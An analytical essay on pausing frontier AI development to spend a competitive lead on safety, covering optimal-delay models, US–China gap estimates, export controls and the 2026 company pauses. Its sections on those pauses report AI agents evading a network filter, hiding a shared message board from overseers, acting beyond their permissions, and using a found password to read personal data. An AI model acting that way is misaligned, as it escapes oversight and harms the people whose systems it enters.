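The left side is the risk that further safety work removes, and the right side is roughly the chance of dying while waiting for a launch that would have succeeded. With Bostrom's life expectancies and a starting risk of 20%, the best delay works out as follows:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | About 8 months |
| 50% | About 2.6 years |
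| 90% | About 15 months |

The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a medium rate. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, it is soon done. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with most of the best delays lasting less than ten years. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay, but it can be a reason to launch sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

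For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, also says a pause at the very end may be sensible but is risky.

This basic model does not include a rival, and a developer's lead would often run out long before the best delay ended. If safety work halves the remaining risk each year, a three-week pause cuts a 20% risk to about 19%, a four-month pause to about 16%, and the best delay of 2.6 years to about 3%.

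Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive now. He notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the best timeline overall depends on important factors he left out. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

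### The case for stopping earlier

A developer that plans to stop at the last safe moment may miss it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been sharing what amounted to a message board. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) says that OpenAI had trained models with access to the board for months and discovered it only after the attack. If a company can overlook this for months, it could also train past a dangerous capability without noticing.

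Measuring the speed of research may not give enough warning either. The slides *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* propose that a developer pause if AI has doubled the pace of its software progress, so that it makes three years of progress, at the 2020–23 rate, in less than 18 months. A company that waited for a full 18-month record would learn of the doubling long after it began. The slides also suggest forecasts, surveys and tests on research tasks, which could give earlier but less certain evidence.

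Even when a company names a stopping point in advance, it can lead to disagreement. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that AI had reached the critical threshold at which they had promised to stop. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had by then invoked its own critical threshold for its Astra model. The company added precautions but still planned to release the model soon and had no interest in an extended pause.

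Another reason to stop earlier is that progress may be fastest near the point of danger. Samuel Hammond, a policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that once AI does all of the research, an advance as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will take 24 hours or less. He says such advances used to take three to six months. If he is right, a company that investigated a warning for a week before stopping would make at least 21 months of progress at the old rate during that week. Limits on computing power could make the real figure much lower, but even in *AI 2027*, where those limits do slow progress, about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress would happen during two weeks of argument.

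Hammond points out that human slowness used to leave gaps between models, which gave researchers time to test them and society time to adapt. He wants developers to create such gaps deliberately between large steps in capability. A developer could use its lead for several short pauses instead of one long one.

Suppose a leader with a four-month lead expects four large steps and doesn't know which one is dangerous. If it spends the whole lead on a pause after one step, it has a one-in-four chance of getting four months after the dangerous step, and otherwise gets none. If it pauses for a month after each step, it is certain to get one month after the dangerous one. Both plans average one month, so the better choice depends on whether the first month of a pause is worth more than later months. It probably is if the leader mainly needs to find out that something is wrong. If it already knows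 and has to build a remedy, one long pause may be better.

Short pauses would also give companies practice at holding back a valuable model. Without that practice, a company would have to learn to do it when the pressure to continue is greatest. Staff would have to agree on who can order a stop, what work it covers and what evidence is enough to resume. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, wants slower development partly so that outside auditors can get plenty of practice overseeing AI companies.

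A trial pause also uses up some of the lead. One week is about 6% of a four-month lead but a third of a three-week one. Stein-Perlman's warning that a company can't use the same lead twice therefore applies most to companies with short leads.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, went further in August 2026. He argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capability research at a frontier developer, even if others continued. He thought the situation was so dangerous that stopping made sense for each developer, and that each one that stopped would make it easier for the others to follow, so he rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. Irving said his argument depended on how great the danger was. Mowshowitz did not think it was great enough yet, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

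If Irving is right, the size of the lead no longer determines when a company should stop or for how long. A company three weeks ahead and a company three months behind would both have reason to stop at once and wait until it was safe to continue.

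## From a company's lead to a country's lead

If one US developer stops alone, another soon passes it. A law that stopped all US developers at once would let them wait until their closest foreign rivals, in China, caught up.

Amodei explained the difference in early 2025 in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Western companies are subject to the same laws, so each knows that the others must take the same precautions. Even the threat of a law helps, because a careless company has to fear that regulators will act against it. No such authority governs both the United States and China. Opponents of US safety laws had argued that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that he still thought in September 2026 that the lead over China limits how far democracies can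 slow down.

As with a company's lead, the limit on total delay is the same whether developers stop or only slow down. If China is seven months behind, US developers can delay by at most seven months in total before China catches up, unless China slows down too.

In the same September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the US lead. But he hoped to gain up to two years, which is longer than any recent estimate of that lead. To gain that much time and stay ahead, the US would need a longer lead, or China would have to progress more slowly.

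### Aschenbrenner's margin for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument about a country's lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. He thought keeping them under control might well require slowing down at critical moments. For example, the US might delay for six months in the middle of the explosion, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research.

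He argued that it could do this only if it had a healthy lead and could "cash in" part of it. A six-month delay would cut a two-year lead to 18 months. If the lead were only two months, he saw no margin for safety, because fear of China's intelligence explosion would almost certainly make the US race through its own without stopping.

Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for military reasons. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the US-led coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, and a six-month pause would give up more than five. A government that accepts his comparison therefore has a strong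 reason not to pause, even if its lead is long.

He called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see its military value, and either side could break the agreement and race to superintelligence. He wanted the US to get ahead and then make other countries accept safety rules, as it did when it offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on nuclear weapons. His plan therefore uses the lead for both safety work and enforcing rules, so each month spent on safety leaves less of the lead for enforcement.

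He didn't think the lead was secure either. He estimated that China's own AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. Over the previous decade, China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the US has in total. He expected better algorithms to be worth as much to the US as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he thought security at US labs was so weak that China could steal them. China might also steal the weights of an automated AI researcher, take fewer precautions than the US and reach superintelligence first. If the leader paused before fixing its security, it could give China time to overtake it using the stolen system.

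Most estimates of the gap in 2026 fall between his two cases, but nearer to two months than two years. If the US led by seven months, his six-month delay would leave it one month ahead.

### Amodei on gaining time through export controls

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) discusses restrictions on selling AI chips to China. He thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. If China could get that many, both China and the US would have such AI. If well-enforced controls prevented this, only the US and its allies would have it, at least for a time. He thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI.

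In that essay, he wanted the lead mainly to keep China from gaining military dominance. In the ChinaTalk interview soon afterwards, he added a second purpose, saying that if the US were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its own systems safe. He said a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding back its rival. Speeding up leaves less time for care, while export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. He thought the US would need some of both, and admitted that the plan might be futile.

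In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei applied the same idea to interpretability research. He called export controls a possible "security buffer" and suggested that democracies might "spend" part of their lead making this research more solid before building truly powerful AI. He believed effective controls could give them a lead of one or two years. He thought any slowdown would be essentially impossible if the US and China reached powerful AI at the same time.

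Whether a lead of one or two years would be enough depends on how soon researchers can reliably diagnose problems inside advanced models. Dario Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he would bet strongly on a reliable way to diagnose such problems within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. A two-year lead starting in 2027 would end in 2029, before that period begins. Anthropic, however, aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and if it met that target, it would need little or none of the lead.

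Both Amodei and Aschenbrenner imagined spending about six months, or a quarter, of a two-year lead. A quarter of a seven-month lead is less than eight weeks.

In 2025, Amodei was sceptical about cooperation with China. He thought treaties might make AI about 10% safer, which was worth having, but that only compelling evidence of danger would make two competing superpowers stop. He told people who wanted a pause that their main task was to find that evidence. His 2026 plan for pacing AI development includes coordination with China, but he wants the US to keep its export controls while it negotiates. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also supports restrictions on chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation.

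### How far behind China is

Estimates of the US lead over China differ partly because they measure different things. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that US frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That range is a usual upper limit, so the typical gap could be smaller.

Epoch AI's average of seven months is based on when developers released their models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to that figure because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

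ChinaTalk also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The estimate starts from the top US labs having about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. Given how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs close about half of that gap.

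| Estimate | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6–12 months | His judgement of US and Chinese frontier models |
| Epoch AI, all Chinese models | 7 months | Average since 2023, by public release |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | 4 months | Average since January 2026, behind the best closed models |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch AI's average plus time that US models spend in internal use |
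| IFP, without distillation | 13 months | The lead that computing power alone should produce |
| IFP, with distillation | 6.5 months | The same lead after Chinese labs learn from US models |

The leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so Epoch AI's four-month figure suggests that the gap in released models was smaller in 2026 than its average since 2023.

The gap may also be smaller in the skill that matters most for automating AI R&D. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the US in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps. In one set of distillation campaigns disclosed by Anthropic, about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges came from the Chinese company MiniMax, which focused on this kind of coding. If Chinese labs are only a few months behind in coding, they could begin automating AI research earlier than their general scores would lead us to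 expect.

### What a US slowdown would do to Chinese progress

ChinaTalk argues that the US could slow down by more than these gaps suggest. It compares Chinese labs to cyclists riding behind a leader to save effort. They distil US models, buy the same training data months later at a much lower price, and learn which methods work without running the failed experiments themselves. If US labs slow down, Chinese labs therefore have less to build on.

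If US labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would close IFP's 6.5-month gap in 6.5 months, provided they could keep up their present pace without new US models. If distillation gives them no lasting ability of their own, they would have to close the gap implied by their computing power, which could take as long as 13 months. The actual time is probably between these figures, because what a lab learns from a rival's model also helps its later research.

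A limit on computing power would shorten the US lead by less than a full stop would. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. A US law that halved the computing power available for capability research would therefore shorten the lead by about three months, and one that cut it by three quarters would shorten the lead by about 6.5 months, roughly all that is left after distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

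It also considers a rule that would make US labs wait longer to release finished models. An extra six months would deprive Chinese labs of about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow. But US labs would keep improving their internal systems during that time, so they would not be spending the lead on safety.

### The AI Futures Project's order of preference

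Even 13 months would be far too short for the AI Futures Project. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out what it wants the US to do:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the group's own Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040.
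3. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

The group wants nobody to build AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. It doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing this for superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up the research. Lifland therefore thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead can provide. If the work took five years, for example, a seven-month lead would cover less than an eighth of it.

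The national lead still matters in this plan because it limits how long the US can wait for a deal. If the US stopped for six months of talks while China continued at its present pace, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. Developing AI "as slowly as possible" would then mean going at close to full speed. China might also gain by drawing out the talks. This danger is smaller if Chinese labs do depend on new US models, or if China pauses during the talks too.

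AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2040*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. The group's later *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be better in practice to regulate domestically first and then extend the rules abroad. One reason, which ChinaTalk also gives, is that slowing US companies would slow China too.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long safety will take. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough to make the risk very small, though he acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright. If the safety work takes a few more months, the US could do it within its lead without China's agreement, but if it takes many years, no plausible lead would be enough. In his plans, Greenblatt similarly distinguishes the time the US government can secure from the much longer time that needs an international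 agreement.

The law Amodei proposes is much closer to what the national lead allows. It would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project modelled such a law on the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Its median estimates were that the law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain. A seven-month lead could absorb either delay as long as China didn't speed up.

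### Washington and Beijing

The US government would have to impose any national pause, and President Trump has refused to slow down. In September 2026 he told reporters that the US was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. His reason was that a slowdown would let China catch up quickly. Any unilateral pause would have that effect, and supporters of spending a lead on safety accept it. Because Trump wants to preserve the lead, lengthening it would not by itself give safety researchers more time.

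His administration has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised in his November essay. A hotline could help one government warn the other about a dangerous system, but it doesn't commit either to slowing down.

Beijing dismissed the September calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that such talk, along with confrontation and malicious competition, would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had given Beijing grounds for suspicion by saying that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI, protect a US monopoly and exclude China from governing the technology.

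These statements reject a slowdown designed to keep the US ahead, so they are weaker evidence about whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries. Amodei said in 2025 that, as he understood it, US delegations had found little Chinese interest in discussing AI safety, but he had not taken part in the talks himself.

Relying on a government can also concentrate power in a regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's November proposals for this reason. He complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also thinks large developers with many lawyers would end up writing the rules and keeping out competitors. A company that spends its own lead avoids both problems.

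### Whether export controls add time or provoke a race

Amodei predicted in 2025 that effective export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that without them the US and China would reach powerful AI at the same time. By November 2026 the US had controls with many gaps, and its lead was somewhere between none and the one or two years he had predicted.

The gap in computing power seems to have grown much more than the gap in models. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the major US companies had about two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose new model was close to US models 7 to 10 months older. ChinaTalk now puts the top US labs' advantage in computing power at 16 times. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the model gap is still roughly 7 to 10 months. A possible explanation, based on IFP's analysis, is that having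 fewer chips slows Chinese labs down, but copying from US models cancels about half of the effect.

Anthropic makes a similar argument for stricter rules. In May 2026, gu-log (2026) summarised a paper in which the company said that Chinese labs get around the controls by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling US models. Anthropic believed the US and its allies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if governments quickly closed these routes. If policymakers instead loosen the controls or fail to build on the existing lead, it expects China to be close to the frontier that year. Anthropic would gain commercially from stricter rules because they would restrain its Chinese competitors.

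Smuggling can get around the controls only on a limited scale. Amodei argued that a buyer might hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. Distillation is harder to stop. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude, and says that hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or how it uses tools, both of which Chinese labs can train on.

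Critics think the controls also make the race worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever first builds something like AGI will win a strategic contest. A Chinese official who reads Amodei's hope for a "commanding and long-lasting lead", or Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, has good reason to want China to move faster. American promises to spend part of the lead on safety would do little to reassure that official, because the US would still be ahead afterwards.

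Controls can lengthen a country's lead even if they provoke a rival to work faster. Suppose they would extend the US lead over China from 7 to 12 months at China's present pace. If China responded by working 1.5 times as fast, it would catch up in 8 months, so the US would still gain a month. If China doubled its pace, it would catch up in 6 months, and the US would lose a month. The controls stop adding time once they make China about 1.7 times as fast.

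Nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without the controls. Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort as soon as its leaders understood what AI could do. If he was right, the controls provoke little that would not have happened anyway. Nvidia, the US chipmaker, argues that the controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers by sending them customers. Amodei accepted in the ChinaTalk interview that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought this was almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. His answer depends on that date, because if safety work takes as long as Lifland expects, much of it would happen after the controls had begun to lose their effect.

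The controls could also help or hinder an agreement. Anthropic argues that a long lead would give democracies more influence in safety discussions with Chinese experts. But China might want easier access to chips in return for a slowdown that inspectors could verify. Amodei wants to coordinate with China without relaxing the controls, so the US would have to persuade China to slow down while refusing it the chips it needs to catch up.

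## What the leading developers held back in 2026

President Trump refused to slow AI development, so nearly all the delays of 2026 were the companies' own decisions. They are the first real test of whether a developer at or near the front will give up part of its position for safety. A delay spends a capability lead only if the company slows its work on more capable systems while its rivals continue, and not all of the five main delays involved such a slowdown.

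| What the company held back | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | Its cyber safeguards weren't ready |
| OpenAI: part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced in August | Possible critical cyber capability in its Astra model |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September | Safety and security work after agents misbehaved |
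| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October, shelved in September | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Stronger security and better alignment |

### Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, after strengthening their cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that until then only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Anthropic wanted these partners to fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos the first model other than OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely.

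According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, one group of unauthorised users got past the restriction on the first day through a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems.

Anthropic kept developing and selling other models. In April it released Claude Opus 4.7, which Mowshowitz described in *AI #164* as presumably the most advanced model available to the public. Having Opus 4.7 to sell made it much easier to hold Mythos back. In the same weeks, Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, and OpenAI gave a restricted group access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less capable counterpart to Mythos. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 Pro, which led Epoch AI's index until June.

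The lead Amodei says Anthropic gave up was therefore its market lead. In October, Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and six months after it told the public about it.

The government imposed another hold soon after the June release, when it had Anthropic take Mythos and a related model, Fable, offline because of a reported way around Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, apparently the only outside expert who had read the report, said the researchers had simply asked the models to "fix this code" and then turned the results into test scripts by hand. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that nobody had got around the safeguards. Anthropic didn't choose this delay, so it isn't evidence either way about the company's willingness to stop. It does show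 how a rule can delay one developer without slowing the others, since by Moussouris's account Fable had given the researchers no more help than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed available.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on its models. It couldn't rule out a critical level of cyber capability in Astra, its next model, and Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Four days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report concluding that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the company followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* describes this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

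OpenAI's pause was narrow. According to its *Path to Astra*, for two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's best released model was slightly behind Anthropic's at the time, so on public evidence OpenAI had no lead. It might have had one in private, because Astra was nearly ready. The pause did no obvious commercial damage. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because Astra was so impressive.

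By the end of August, Anthropic too had paused some work, suspending certain cyber tests and the use of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports, from the company's share prospectus, that a mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet and that four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, used it to get administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

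OpenAI's September pause went much further. According to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, whereas a leader following the proposal would stop before reaching the danger.

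Even so, this delay came closer to the proposal than any other in 2026. OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models while its competitors carried on. The company later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it did this "at a real competitive cost", though it gave no figure. It also complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers worked to comparable standards.

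In the same month, according to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes did things it did not have permission to do in internal tests. Anthropic, by contrast, had held Mythos back mainly because of what people might do with it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that the Press Trust of India described. By late October Mowshowitz considered it clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. OpenAI had lost first place in the market, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that was due to the pause and how much to Anthropic building a better model.

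### Anthropic's delayed training run

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. He also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company got better at detecting misuse.

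Anthropic used the time partly to reassign employees. It had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the second group was roughly 2% of its workforce, though a larger share of its technical staff.

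Anthropic also changed where and how it trains models. Its most sensitive models now run on restricted computing clusters, which are harder to steal from. The company said it had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own. For alignment, it was improving its training data and environments, and had begun to check major new algorithms before using them to see whether they would make models harder to monitor.

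Much of this work protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public, so even a company that cared only about staying ahead might reasonably spend a few weeks on it.

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, supports part of Amodei's account. In it, the company said it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. The length is consistent with Amodei's six weeks, and the date shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the essay. But reports of this passage mention only theft as the reason, while Amodei also gives alignment. Anthropic may have added the alignment work later, or it may have given only the reason that mattered most to investors.

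Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that such measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Mowshowitz read other parts of the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also concluded that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did.

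The November essay makes a small exception to that. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment. In June the company had offered to slow down only if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. Neither the 14-day wait nor the six-week delay has that condition.

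### How much time these measures buy

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is much less than the gap of about three weeks between the two front-runners. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Under the formula for spending a lead, Anthropic would be working at about 93–95% of its normal speed for those six weeks. It stopped one training run but continued most other work. Researchers can test new methods on smaller models, so the large run starts in January with better methods than it would have had in November. They can also improve existing models with further training. In a note to his essay, summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei says that smaller-scale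 research will recover some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

If better methods make up for the late start, the main loss is that researchers go without the new model as a tool for six weeks. Suppose the new model would make research k times as fast and arrives T days late. The company then loses about

T(1 − 1/k) days.

A 42-day delay to a model that speeds up research by 6% sets research back by about 2.4 days. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's, but it shows how a long delay to one run can have such a small effect. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set research back by 21 days.

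The calculation would be wrong if the delayed model were the dangerous one. That model would arrive up to six weeks later, minus any time recovered by continuing research. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" and compares it with the gap between companies. That makes sense for when the next Claude arrives, but Lifland is asking when AI becomes dangerous, and several more models may come before then.

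A waiting period has more effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new model. Lifland reports the effect on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the median delays would be about two weeks for the first milestone and four weeks for the second. With the legal wait of 60 to 90 days, they would be about two months and three and a half to five months. Each day of waiting therefore adds very roughly one day before the first milestone and two before the second, whereas each day of the pretraining delay adds less than two hours.

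The same simple formula helps to explain this. If each of four successive models makes research one and a half times as fast, a 14-day wait delays development by about 4.7 days per model, or 19 days in total. The rule also has more effect as development speeds up. A company that takes 90 days to build each model loses at most 16% of the time in which its newest model could speed up research, but one that takes only 14 days could never use its newest model to build the next.

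These medians are highly uncertain, and the estimates for the longer wait assume a law that covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could perhaps make many small improvements without triggering it. Lifland welcomes the 14-day rule, partly because it gives Anthropic practice, but he wants a legal waiting period longer than 90 days.

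### Slowing every developer at once

Most of the public proposals of 2026 would slow all the leading developers together, so that none loses its place, rather than have one developer spend its lead. The word "pacing" comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July, which eventually had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially supported the letter, according to Fist and Khan in *should we pace ai self improvement*.

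The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing. It doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

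Supporters and critics disagreed about how drastic pacing would be. Daniel Eth, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. On that view, a paced industry could still move faster than it does today.

In September Amodei set out a plan with three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

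1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can verify its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

His reasons for acting then were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Musk and Altman in endorsing the essay that day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

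Amodei's November essay turned the plan into five principles for a US law:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
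- A waiting period would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. A qualified agency could extend it.
- The government would block models that reached certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is the clearest example of how a common rule preserves a lead. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model three weeks before OpenAI finishes an equally good one, and the law requires both to wait 75 days. Anthropic can use its model for research on day 75 and OpenAI on day 96, so the gap is still three weeks. If only Anthropic waited, OpenAI could start using its model 54 days before Anthropic.

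Amodei's law would set a common rule only for developers at or near the frontier, so those further behind could catch up until they came within its scope. Lifland also doubts the fifth principle, because nobody can yet measure well enough whether safeguards match a model's capabilities. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes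 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI has begun to publish its own progress on this measure even though competitors could learn from it. But perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, and later training can make a model much better at acting as an agent without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The thresholds would therefore have to rely heavily on the other tests.

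OpenAI wants common standards and Amodei wants a law, both so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Neither proposal requires any company to be ahead, but rivals or governments would have to agree. Until they do, a developer that wants more time has to give up some of its competitive position to get it.

### What outsiders can check

In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. The pauses that followed partly meet his challenge, but only if they happened as the companies describe.

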